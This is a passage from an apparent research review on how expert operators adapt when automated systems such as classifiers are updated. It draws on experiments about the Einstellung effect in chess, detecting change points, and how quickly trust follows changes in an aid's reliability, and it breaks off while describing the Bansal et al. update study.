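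Participants then get a problem with jars of 23, 49 and 3 quarts and a target of 20. The formula still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but filling the 23-quart jar and pouring off 3 quarts is much easier (23 − 3 = 20). *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that more than 80% of Luchins's participants missed the shorter method on problems like this one.

In the last problem, the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 quarts and the target is 25. The formula gives 42, and only the short method works (28 − 3 = 25). In a clear case of negative transfer, 64% of people who had practised the formula failed to solve a problem of this kind, compared with 5% of people who had not. Crooks and McNeil (2009) found that further practice with the formula worsened performance (*Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*).

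The two kinds of problem correspond to different situations after an update. An operator whose old workaround still gives an acceptable result has no reason to look for the better method that the new version allows. If the workaround stops working, she knows she needs another method, but Luchins's participants often couldn't find one.

### A familiar checkmate

Luchins's participants had practised for only a few minutes. Researchers can test real experts in chess, where ratings measure skill precisely. Bilalić and colleagues showed 34 strong players a position and asked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. The position allowed a five-move smothered mate, a pattern all young players learn, in which a player sacrifices the queen to make an enemy piece block its own king's escape. It also allowed a less familiar mate in three moves.

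Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter mate, typically for seven to ten seconds. Players who failed to find the three-move mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible. All of them found the shorter mate this time, so they already had the necessary knowledge. The researchers also gave this second position to 24 weaker players.

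| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short mate when the familiar one was possible | Found it when the familiar one was blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | – |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

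Below grandmaster level, experts who could see the familiar mate did about as well as players three standard deviations (600 rating points) weaker who could not see it. A player almost never loses to someone that much weaker. Each group had only 6 to 11 players, so the estimate is rough, but four other positions gave a similar result.

Twelve other experts who saw both solutions predicted, on average, that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but none did. An experienced operator may be just as wrong about what her colleagues will notice after an update.

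In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same researchers tracked expert players' eyes as they worked on such a problem. The players said they were searching for a better solution, but they kept looking at features of the one they had already found. The researchers concluded that the first idea directs attention towards information that fits it, without the person realising. If so, an operator who sincerely reports having searched for new kinds of error may have looked mostly where the old kinds occurred.

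The familiar solution continued to slow players for a time after it was removed. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report that players who had first seen the position with the smothered mate took 78 seconds to solve the blocked version, while equally skilled players who had not seen that position took 37 seconds.

People resist a familiar answer more easily when it is obviously bad. In a later eye-tracking experiment, all the experts avoided a familiar move that was a blunder, and they gradually stopped looking at it. But players don't always recognise that a familiar move is bad. In one position used by Bilalić and colleagues, the familiar move led to a forced loss, yet only 13% of candidate masters found the right move.

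### Why the strongest players did better

All six grandmasters found the three-move mate. In the four other positions, grandmasters and international masters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. The strongest players did not search for longer. They sometimes thought of the less familiar solution first, and when they didn't, they were still more likely than weaker players to find it.

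Another experiment is closer to the problem of outdated knowledge. Twelve specialists in one chess opening saw three similar positions. In the first, the standard plan was to advance a certain pawn. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square, which made the advance a mistake. The players solved both correctly. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had moved, and the advance was good again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven other players did. Most players considered the advance but judged it bad.

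Their rule about the bishop had been right until something else changed. Similarly, an operator who has learned to dismiss a detector's alerts in heavy rain may keep dismissing them after retraining has fixed the problem. The rain looks the same as before, so the operator still takes it as a sign that the alert is false.

Bilalić and colleagues concluded that the way to avoid inflexibility is more expertise. That may be good advice for chess players, but it's doubtful for operators. Grandmasters resisted the familiar solution because they knew more chess, and such knowledge is quite specific. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), players solved problems from their own openings about as well as players one standard deviation stronger in general skill. What a grandmaster has learned about a position remains true because the rules of chess stay the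 same, but a software update can make an operator's knowledge false. More years with the old version would not have taught her anything about the new one.

### Bridge and tax law under new rules

The psychologists Robert Sternberg and Peter Frensch had expert and novice bridge players play a modified version of the game against a computer. Some changes affected the surface of the game and others its deep structure. Renaming the suits, for example, would be a surface change, while a new rule about who leads the next round would be a deep one because it would upset a player's strategy. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, mentions a version with a different bidding procedure.

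As Bilalić and colleagues describe the results, changes to the game's appearance hurt novices more, while deep changes hurt experts more. *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (Kilov, 2021) instead reports that experts generally suffered more than novices from any rule change. In both accounts, experts suffered more from deep changes, which are the closest laboratory match to an update that alters how a system works.

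However, the experts still outperformed the novices at the modified game, because they had more skill to lose.

Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game in which bridge experts are no longer experts, so the experiments can't show that experts are inflexible within their own field. This is a reasonable point about expertise, but the experiments are no less relevant to system updates, because an operator whose system has changed is also using skills she learned under different rules.

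A study of accountants found a clearer disadvantage for experts. Marchant and colleagues (1991) had experts and novices read about a new tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. Wiley reports that the experts were less likely than the novices to apply the law correctly, even though they had just read about it, much as an operator might read a release note.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Hecht and Proffitt (1995) found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container, apparently because their work had taught them to think about liquids differently. A more carefully controlled replication found the opposite. Kilov also cites a study in which surgeons' years of practice did not predict how well they performed on a keyhole-surgery simulator, although practice on that simulator did, so their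 old learning failed to help but did not make them worse.

### The theory of cognitive entrenchment

Sternberg wrote in 1996 that an expert can become "entrenched" in a way of doing things. In 2010 the management scholar Erik Dane developed this idea into a theory. He proposed that as people gain expertise, their knowledge of a field becomes more detailed and tightly connected, which makes it hard to revise. He called this cognitive entrenchment. It should make experts more likely to fixate on familiar solutions, slower to adapt to new conditions and less likely to produce radical ideas.

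Dane did not think entrenchment was inevitable. He expected less of it among experts who work in fast-changing conditions or who give some of their attention to matters outside their field. If he is right, an operator whose system changes every month should adapt better than one whose system has stayed the same for ten years. But the paper was theoretical, and Dane did not test these predictions in it.

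The chess results, published two years earlier, count against a simple version of the theory, since the players with the most expertise were the least fixated. Later studies of careers had mixed results. Mannucci and Yong (2018) found that deep knowledge helped the creativity of people in Hollywood animation more at the start of their careers, while broad knowledge helped more later on, roughly as entrenchment would predict. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) studied mathematicians after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which made some areas of mathematics change faster. Specialists gained an advantage over generalists in those areas. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that specialists adapt slowly, although it fits Dane's suggestion that change keeps experts flexible.

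Both career studies measured creative work, whereas an operator after an update has to stop acting on something that used to be true. The study of accountants is better evidence about that task, but one study of one tax rule can't establish a general theory.

### Training people to adapt

In the 1980s, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki introduced the concept of adaptive expertise to explain why some experts can transfer what they know to new situations better than others. In Next Level Lab's *Adaptive Expertise* (2021), the concept includes the ability to let go of information that is no longer useful.

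One way to encourage flexibility is to teach people why a procedure works as well as how to carry it out. Kieras and Bovair (1984) showed that people who learned a model of a device along with its procedures did better on new problems. Schaafstal and colleagues (2000) found a large improvement in transfer when they taught a model of a device together with a general method of troubleshooting.

In *Training for Generalization*, Billman, Catrambone and colleagues tested whether the way trainers combine principles and procedures also matters. They taught two groups, 27 engineering students in total, to run simulated equipment from the International Space Station. Both groups received the same information and practised the same procedures, but one learned the principles and procedures separately, while the other had to connect them, for instance by finding the step in a procedure that produced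 a change shown on a diagram.

The students then faced tasks unlike those in training. When they had to write a procedure for testing a valve, the median score was 15 for students who had connected the material and 5 for the others. The students who had connected the material also did better on a task that required combining parts of different procedures, but the groups succeeded about equally often on three of the five practical tasks. The researchers call the study exploratory. The students also had to do new things with the same equipment, which is easier in one respect than doing a familiar job after the equipment has changed.

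The timing of an explanation may also matter. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths gave people a prediction task that they could do fairly well with a simple shortcut or better with a more complex strategy. A diagram explaining the relationships helped people adopt the better strategy if they saw it at the start, but not once they had come to rely on the shortcut. A briefing that arrives with an update may therefore come too late for operators who have learned only the procedure.

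Principles are also harder to teach for a classifier than for a cooling system. Trainers can explain how a threshold works, or why most alerts are false when targets are rare, and those explanations stay true after an update. But if the developers can't say why a retrained model now errs on different images, trainers have no principle to teach about the new errors, and operators would need examples of them instead.

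### Which experts are at risk

The evidence does not show that experts generally adapt worse than beginners. Competent people who have long used one version and know few alternatives are probably most at risk when an update changes how the system works but the old response still looks reasonable. A redesigned screen should give them less trouble than it gives novices, because they still understand the job. Experts with wider knowledge should adapt better than they do, if some of that knowledge applies to the new version.

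The bridge players and the accountants at least had definite new rules to follow, which an operator of a retrained classifier may not.

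## Experiments on noticing that an uncertain system has changed

After a developer retrains a classifier, its operator may have to use the errors she happens to see to work out what has changed. This is difficult because the system also made errors before the update. A classifier that is right 90% of the time makes three or more errors in ten outcomes about 7% of the time by chance. If its accuracy falls to 80%, it still makes at most one error in ten outcomes 38% of the time, so it will often look as good as the old version.

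A change point is the moment when the probabilities governing a system's behaviour shift. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people detect change points, mostly using coloured balls or series of numbers. In these simple tasks, they can compare people with an ideal observer, which makes the best mathematically possible use of all the evidence.

### How much evidence an ideal observer needs

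An ideal observer compares how likely each outcome would be if the system had changed and if it had not. An error is twice as likely at 80% accuracy as at 90%, so each error doubles the odds that accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%. A correct outcome is slightly less likely at 80%, so it multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. These multipliers, called likelihood ratios, are easier to combine by adding their natural logarithms. An error adds 0.69 units of evidence and a correct outcome subtracts 0.12, so about six correct outcomes cancel one error.

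If accuracy really has fallen to 80%, each checked outcome yields on average:

0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 units. An observer who starts from even odds therefore needs about 67 checked outcomes to reach them. If she can check only one use in ten, she needs about 670 uses. The figures are very different for other changes.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Checked outcomes needed | Uses, if she checks one in ten |
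|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 6 | 60 |
| 90% | 80% | 67 | 670 |
| 90% | 85% | 245 | 2,450 |
| 99% | 98% | 765 | 7,650 |

A deterioration is hardest to notice in a very reliable system because errors are so rare. The error rate doubles in both the second and last rows, but the change in the last row takes more than ten times as long to detect.

These figures are approximate because they assume that evidence accumulates at its average rate. Over 67 outcomes, the standard deviation of the total evidence is about 2.7 units, nearly as large as the total, so some observers would reach 20 to 1 much earlier and others much later. The figures are also a best case, because the observer knows both accuracies, starts counting at the change point and forgets nothing. If she began by thinking there was a 1% chance of a change, she would need about 170 outcomes instead of 67.

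Real observers don't know when to start counting. For a source that can switch back and forth at any time, *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* gives the best rule as:

L(n) = ψ(L(n−1), H) + LLR(n)

L is the observer's belief in log odds, and LLR is the evidence from the latest observation. H is the hazard rate, the chance of a switch at each step. The function ψ weakens the old belief to allow for a possible switch since the last observation. If H is 1%, for example, the observer can never start a new step more than 99% sure of the source, however much evidence she has seen. The more often she expects switches, the faster she should discount what she has learned.

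A user who counts all errors together can also miss an update that moves errors from one kind of case to another, as happened with the retrained spam filter. If the filter's accuracy on invoices fell from 98% to 70%, she could detect the drop by checking about five invoices. But if one message in 50 is an invoice and she checks one message in ten, she would receive about 2,500 messages before she had checked five invoices. She would also have to keep a separate count for invoices and for every other kind of message that the update might have affected.

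### Judging when a process has switched

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how far people depart from the ideal when judging whether a system has changed. Forty people watched a computer draw ten balls, one at a time, starting with a bin of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer had a fixed chance of switching permanently to a bin of mostly blue balls. After each draw, participants estimated the probability that the computer had already switched.

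Massey and Wu used 12 versions of this process. The signals were noisy when the two bins were similar (one 60% red, the other 60% blue) and precise when they were very different (one 90% red, the other 90% blue). The chance of a switch before each draw ranged from 2% in the most stable version to 20% in the least stable. Participants could see these numbers throughout, and they earned more for accurate answers.

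The same evidence should lead to very different conclusions in different versions of the experiment. If the first two balls are blue, the probability of a switch is only 17% when the bins are 60/40 and the chance of switching is 5%, but over 90% when the bins are 90/10 and the chance is 20%. Participants distinguished between such cases, but too little. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people react mainly to the signals they see and too little to the process that produces them.

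As a result, people under-reacted most when signals were precise and the process was unstable. In the version with the most precise signals and the least stable process, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimates by 23 percentage points but raised them by only 12. In the version with the noisiest signals and the most stable process, it should have raised them by 6 points but raised them by 2.

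In another of their studies, 50 people predicted the colour of the next ball instead of stating a probability. In the most precise and unstable version, they first predicted blue when the evidence implied a 90% chance that the switch had happened. In the noisiest and most stable version, they strongly over-reacted, first predicting blue when the chance was only 11%. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than an ideal observer would.

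The overall tendency differed between the two tasks. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state a probability start from their last answer and adjust it too little, whereas a choice between red and blue allows no small adjustments. An operator who accepts or dismisses an alert is also making a choice, so the choice task seems the better guide to her behaviour.

Experience helped only somewhat. In *Learning to Detect Change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013), 240 people each completed 20 rounds of a single version of the task and were shown after every round when the switch had occurred. Average earnings rose from 84% to 87% of an ideal observer's. People improved significantly in some versions and hardly at all in others, and system neglect persisted to the end.

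People over-reacted when signals were noisy and the system was stable. A classifier whose accuracy may have dropped from 90% to 80% gives noisy signals, and it is stable if its developer rarely updates it. Its operator might therefore see changes that had not happened and abandon a system that was working as well as ever. Under-reaction should be more common when updates are frequent and their effects are obvious.

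However, the participants had little to do except look for a switch, and they knew exactly how likely one was. An operator who is busy with other work and has no reason to suspect an update may attribute the same errors to chance.

### Learning rates after a sudden change

Many researchers describe this kind of learning with a delta rule, in which a person corrects each prediction by a fraction of the last error. That fraction is the learning rate. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* uses the example of a share whose price varies slightly around $10 and then jumps to around $20. With a learning rate of 0.2, a trader who expected $10 and sees $20 would next predict $12, and after five days at the new price she would still predict less than $17. With a rate of 0.8, she would catch up almost at once, but she would overreact to meaningless daily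 movements while the price was stable.

The solution is to learn quickly after a change and slowly at other times. In 2010 Nassar and colleagues published a model that does this, along with a task in which people predict the next number in a series whose average occasionally jumps. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives the model's learning rate as:

α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

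Here Ω is the probability that the average has just jumped, and τ measures how uncertain the person still is about the current average. Suppose she expects 150, with a standard deviation of 10, and thinks that one time in ten the average jumps to anywhere between 0 and 300. Ω is about 1% if the next number is 155 and about 97% if it is 190. With τ at 0.1, she should move her prediction 11% of the way to the new number in the first case and 97% of the way in the second.

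In *Consistency within change*, 219 people did a task in which they moved a bucket to catch particles. Their learning rates rose sharply when the particles began to come from somewhere new, then levelled off within a few trials. The same pattern appeared when they repeated the task later.

Noticing a change is harder for a classifier's operator than for someone tracking a number, because each outcome can only be right or wrong. No single outcome is as surprising as a 190 when she expected 150, and one more error can at most double her odds that accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%. *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* compared how the same 96 people tracked numbers and probabilities. Their estimates correlated with ideal estimates at 0.96 for numbers and 0.80 for probabilities. After a change point, their learning rate jumped briefly for numbers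 but stayed raised for longer for probabilities, as it should when evidence takes longer to build up.

### People who expect change

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, found that people learn faster when conditions change often. If people simply clung to what they had learned, they would learn slowly whether or not conditions changed. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which was correct each time. For 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. For another 170 trials, the more likely colour was correct 80% of the time, but it switched between blue and green every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the participants did the changeable phase first.

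Participants gave new outcomes more weight when conditions were changeable, whichever of the two phases came first. On average, their learning rates in each phase were close to those of an ideal learner that had to infer from the outcomes alone how often conditions changed. This fits Dane's suggestion that experts stay flexible in fast-changing fields, although Behrens and colleagues measured adaptation within a single session rather than over a career.

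The finding also explains how inertia could be reasonable. After a year with a system that never changed, an operator has good reason to treat a few extra errors as chance. At the extreme, she might assume that the system's accuracy never changes and estimate it by averaging every outcome she has checked. If the system was right in 900 of the first 1,000 outcomes and then in 80 of the next 100, she would still put its accuracy at 89%. With a delta rule and a learning rate of 0.05, her estimate would by then be close to 80%, but it would also vary by about 5 points either way while the system stayed the same, which is half the size of the drop she needs to detect. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* applies both models to people's judgements of an automated aid, a topic in trust research.

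Behrens and colleagues found that people adjusted almost ideally to the rate of change, whereas Massey and Wu found that they adjusted too little. The tasks may explain the difference. Behrens's participants experienced long runs of stable or changeable conditions, while most of Massey and Wu's saw the chance of a switch on screen and faced a different version of the task in each round. Li and colleagues gave people more experience of one version, which reduced system neglect without removing it. The choice of task also matters beyond these studies, since *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* reports different patterns of updating across common tasks like the one Behrens used.

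The safest conclusion is that frequent updates should make operators quicker to revise their expectations, provided they can see the results. Behrens's participants learned the correct colour after every choice, and each swap reversed the odds. Operators who seldom learn whether their system was right have little chance to discover how changeable it is, even if it changes every week.

### Revising beliefs in steps

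In 2014 Gallistel and colleagues reported that people revise their estimates only occasionally, rather than a little after every observation as a delta rule implies. Participants watched a computer draw coloured rings from a box and used a slider to show their estimate of the share of each colour. They left the slider alone for many draws, then moved it by a small or large step. They could also press one button to report that the box had changed and another to retract that report. Gallistel and colleagues concluded that people keep a hypothesis until the evidence against it becomes strong enough.

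If people revise their estimates in steps, operators would seem inert for long periods and then suddenly change their minds. But Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, showed that the steps depend partly on how much work it takes to respond. They had 60 people estimate the share of blue rings over 2,000 draws. Half had to drag a slider and then click a separate button to change an estimate, while for the other half the slider followed the mouse. The first group left their estimates alone for 25 draws on average, compared with 6 for the second.

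Forsgren and colleagues suggest that people may update a private estimate continually and report it only when the change seems worth the effort. If so, an operator who keeps using a system in the old way may already doubt it, and may be putting off the effort of changing her settings or routine.

To test whether a warning helped, the researchers told half of the participants that the contents of the box might change throughout the task, quickly or slowly, and told the others nothing. The warned participants' estimates were off by 21 percentage points on average, and the others' by 30. The warning mostly helped people for whom changing an estimate took effort. Their average error was 16 points with the warning and 31 without it. Even a notice that does not specify what will change or when could therefore help a system's users.

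### Gradual change

Gallistel and colleagues had studied abrupt changes, so people may have revised their estimates in steps because the share of each colour in the box also changed in steps. To rule this out, Ricci and Gallistel (2017) made the share rise and fall smoothly. People still revised their estimates in steps and tracked the share fairly accurately, with an average error of 16 points, but only four people took part in the condition with a regular cycle.

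Forsgren and colleagues first used the same cycle of 200 draws, without warning participants that the contents might change, and could not reproduce that accuracy. The average error was 33 points, compared with 25 points for people who had a slower cycle of 500 draws. The researchers' later experiment with warnings also used the slower cycle. Only the group that had both the warning and the more laborious slider did as well as Ricci and Gallistel's participants.

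In that later experiment, slow reactions accounted for only 13% to 20% of the error and too few adjustments for 5% to 14%, so most of the error had other causes. Afterwards, about 35 of the 60 participants could draw the back-and-forth pattern, though they struggled with its size and timing.

There is much less evidence on gradual change than on abrupt change. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), whom Li and colleagues cite, found system neglect when people tracked a continuously changing series. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* modelled a task with both kinds of change, and its model fitted people's behaviour better when it learned the speed of a drift separately from sudden jumps. This suggests that results on jumps may not apply to drifts. None of these experiments reproduces a situation an operator might face, in which a system she already trusts slowly becomes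 less accurate.

Frequent retraining could lower a system's accuracy through a series of small abrupt changes. If one update lowers accuracy from 90% to 89%, an ideal observer needs more than 5,000 checked outcomes to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the system has changed. Ten such updates would lower accuracy to 80%, a drop the same observer could detect in about 67 outcomes if she still compared the system with the original version. An operator who adjusts her idea of normal after each update might never notice the decline.

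## Experiments on how fast trust follows a change in reliability

Since the early 1990s, researchers have recorded how quickly people's trust in an automated system and reliance on it change when the system gets better or worse. People who work with automation have to judge how reliable it is and also decide whether to let it do the job, whereas people who watch coloured balls or rings only have to estimate a probability.

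### The pasteurisation plant

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, parts of which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. The researchers then introduced faults that made the plant depart from its settings. A 20% fault, for example, might make a pump set to 14 run at about 11 or 17. Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reports that brief and continuous faults both affected trust over several trials.

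Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model to the operators' trust ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in _Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation_, give it in a form equivalent to:

T(t) = 0.57 T(t−1) − 0.74 F(t) + 0.30 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, and t is the current trial. F is the size of the fault, from 0 (none) to 4 (largest), and P is the plant's performance as a percentage of its best. Current trust is 57% of trust on the previous trial, minus a penalty for any current fault, plus an amount that rises with the plant's current performance. The two remaining terms adjust for the previous trial's fault and performance, which that trial's trust already reflects. Adding earlier trials did not improve the fit, so in this model older events affect current trust only through their effect on the previous trial's trust.

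The equation implies that trust recovers fairly quickly. Suppose the largest fault occurs and performance holds steady. If the fault lasts one trial, trust drops by 3 points, but is only 0.5 points below normal on the next trial and 0.3 on the one after. If the fault persists, trust settles about 4.1 points below normal. Once the fault ends, trust is still 1.2 points below normal on the first good trial and within 0.25 points of normal by the fourth.

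These figures come from inexperienced operators, and nobody can convert a trial into minutes of work in another job. The psychologist Victor Riley pointed out that the simulated plant ran much more slowly than military flying.

In the equation, trust also recovers the same way it falls, because the same coefficients apply in both directions. The operators' trust did not always follow this pattern. Gao and Lee (2006) report in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* that trust failed to recover fully when the automation controlling a pump improved.

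### Beliefs that stay where they were

More recent experiments ask people to estimate a system's accuracy, so that researchers can compare these estimates with ideal ones. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do three tasks of ten trials each with one simulated AI assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. On each trial, participants answered for themselves or let the assistant answer, saw whether the assistant was right, and estimated the chance that it would be right next time.

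The ideal estimate after c successes and f failures is:

p = (S p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p₀ is the person's initial belief and S is how firmly they hold it, measured as a number of imaginary earlier trials. Someone who starts at 70% with an S of 10 should drop to 64% after one failure or rise to 73% after one success. To estimate S, the researchers asked people beforehand what they would believe after a single correct or incorrect answer.

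Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the formula prescribed. Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Those who ended a task 10 points more confident in the assistant began the next one 3 to 4 points more confident. Some carry-over is reasonable when the same assistant does every task. Experience with an old version of a system could affect first judgements of a new one in the same way.

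*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026) reanalyses the same 7,200 trials and reports that people's stated belief did not change at all after 67.3% of them and changed by less than 5 points after 76.4%. The average of half therefore does not mean that people took half-sized steps every time. The slope, which is 1 when reports move exactly as far as the formula prescribes, depended heavily on which reports the researchers included.

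| Reports included | Slope |
|---|---|
| All | 0.494 |
| Excluding tasks best described by no updating | 0.682 |
| Only tasks in which the person's report changed at least twice | 0.719 |
| Only reports that changed | 0.949 |

The overall figure therefore combines many reports that did not change with a smaller number that changed by about the right amount. This undermines the claim that people update uniformly weakly, at least in what they report. People were more likely to change their report when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

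Biswas and colleagues caution that the last figure does not show near-perfect learning, because it excludes every case in which the person's report did not change. In those cases the person's belief may have changed slightly, but they rounded the change away or did not bother to enter it, as may have happened in Forsgren's experiments with coloured rings. Suppose someone's belief falls by 3 points after each of several failures, half as far as it should, but she reports only multiples of ten. Her report would stay the same for a few trials and then drop by 10 points, more than the latest failure justified. Weak but steady updating would then look like inertia with occasional strong updating.

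Rounding probably doesn't explain why some participants never changed a report after feedback in all 30 trials. The outcomes they saw contradicted their beliefs as strongly as other people's did. Their estimates began about 30 points away from the assistant's true accuracy and ended just as far away, while everyone else's ended 21 points away. With an S of 10, ten outcomes should move a belief about halfway to the truth, which here would be 15 points, more than rounding to the nearest ten can hide. Boredom with the slider could still explain some of the unchanged reports.

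People's AI literacy, confidence and general trust in automation did not predict whose reports would stay flat. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) had more success with a different measure. It sorted users of an automated threat detector into three patterns of changing trust and predicted a person's pattern with 70% accuracy.

### Losing and regaining trust

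Trust seems easier to lose than to regain. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found that automation failures affected trust more than successes did. In earlier experiments by Muir and Moray (1996), any sign of incompetence reduced trust, which otherwise changed little with experience.

However, an ideal observer would also react more strongly to failures by a system she expects to succeed. If she believes the system is right 90% of the time, with an S of 10, one failure should lower her estimate by 8 percentage points and one success should raise it by only 1. To show a bias, researchers have to find a stronger reaction to failure than the surprise justifies. In the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, people were slightly less likely to change their reports after a success than after an equally surprising failure. This hints at a bias, but the difference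 may also reflect that reports near the top of the scale had little room to rise.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) describes an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which an aid's reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50% over 300 trials. Trust declined in both groups, including the one whose aid became perfect. In a second experiment, trust rose when the aid started at 70%. A bad start may therefore do more lasting harm to trust than a comparable failure later.

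Gao and Lee explain this without assuming that people hold grudges. In their model, trust follows a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.5, and operators switch between automatic and manual control only when the gap between their trust in the automation and their self-confidence passes a threshold. The threshold makes reliance change in jumps, which matches a later version of the pasteurisation experiment, where 24 people mostly spent either all or none of a four-minute trial in automatic mode.

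How operators respond to a repair depends on whether they can see how well the automation works when they aren't using it. An air traffic controller can watch a radar's performance even while ignoring its information, but someone who sorts copies by hand learns nothing about the photocopier's automatic sorter. When Gao and Lee simulated both situations, operators returned to the repaired automation sooner if they could observe it while not using it. The researchers suggest that this may be why trust recovered quickly in some experiments and slowly in others.

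Accounts conflict on how quickly people switch back to automation after it fails. Raeth and Reising report Riley's view that a pilot who can do the job manually will turn failed automation off quickly and turn it back on slowly, and they say his data support this. But Gao and Lee cite Riley's 1994 thesis among the studies in which people did not delay switching back.

An operator who has switched off a poor version could thus miss the improvement in the next one, and an operator who trusts a good version may not be watching when it gets worse. Muir and Moray found that people monitored automation less the more they trusted it, and Lee also found that people monitored distrusted automation more often.

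### When trust and reliance part

Trust usually helps to predict reliance. In the pasteurisation experiments, a model based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained 61% to 87% of the variation in how much people used the automatic controllers. In the original experiment by Biswas and colleagues, each 10-point increase in participants' belief in the assistant's accuracy raised the odds that they would let it answer by a little under a fifth.

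Holland and colleagues showed 80 people images made up of blue and orange squares in nearly equal numbers and asked which colour was more common. Participants answered, saw an aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in six steps for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half.

Trust ratings did not change significantly in either group. But when the aid disagreed with them, people whose aid was improving tended to adopt its answer more often over time, while people whose aid was declining tended to adopt it less often. These two trends differed significantly from each other, although neither was statistically significant on its own.

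People may not have noticed any difference in the aid's reliability, although the result looks as if they adjusted their behaviour without adjusting their trust. They got no feedback on whether their answers were right. A perfect aid contradicts a person only when her first answer is wrong, which is probably when she was least sure of it. An aid that guesses also contradicts her when she is right and fairly confident. She would therefore be more likely to switch answers when the better aid contradicted her, even if she had learned nothing about it.

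Feedback did not make trust follow reliability either. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the task with 80 people who saw the correct answer after every trial. Those who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, and average trust in both groups stayed about the same for all 300 trials. The difference between groups is less certain than the reported test suggests, because the test appears to treat repeated ratings from one person as independent. Average trust could also have stayed level while individuals' trust moved in opposite directions. Still, the aid's reliability changed by 50 percentage points, and an ideal observer would have noticed within a few dozen trials at most.

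### Whether slow revision is sensible

The formula that Biswas and colleagues used already allows for the slow revision that a system's stable history can justify. A larger S means smaller steps, and the steps shrink further as outcomes accumulate. In their strictest analysis, the researchers estimated S only from participants' predictions of how far one outcome would shift their beliefs. On average, participants then shifted their beliefs about half as far as those predictions implied. They may have overestimated how much they would react, but a firm opening belief can't explain the gap.

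A better defence of inertia is that checking takes effort. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) present a game-theory model in which trusting a system means checking it less often. One type of user checks every time until the system has behaved well for several rounds, then checks only occasionally, and returns to constant checking after seeing one bad result. In the model, safe systems came into wide use only if users could still manage to check at least occasionally and developers faced penalties greater than the extra cost of safety.

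This supports light checking of a stable system, but the model's rule for returning to constant checking would not suit a classifier. Developers in the model are either safe or unsafe, so one bad result proves that a developer is unsafe, whereas a classifier makes some errors even when nothing has changed.

Revising trust slowly makes sense only while the old and new outcomes come from the same system. Operators who learn that a system has been replaced have reason to lower S, the number of cases their earlier estimate counts for. Suppose an operator thinks a classifier is 90% accurate, and a new version gets 12 of the first 20 checked cases right. She should now estimate its accuracy at 85% if S is 100, or 70% if S is 10.

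The researchers in these experiments varied how often a system succeeded or failed, but they did not tell participants that a new version had replaced the one they knew. Lee and Moray's operators saw faults in a plant, Holland's participants moved to a new imaginary soil site when the aid's reliability changed, and Biswas's participants moved to a new task. The results are therefore a better guide to unannounced updates than to announced ones.

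## Experiments in which a machine-learning model is updated

An update can make a model more accurate and still lead its users to worse decisions. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a game about box-like objects, in which an update changed the AI assistant's errors halfway through.

### A better assistant and a worse score

Players judged whether 150 objects were defective, one after another, with help from an assistant named Marvin. They could see an object's shape, colour and size but not its contents. Marvin had data on every feature and recommended "defective" or "not defective". The player either accepted this recommendation or chose "compute", which always gave the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while computing earned nothing.

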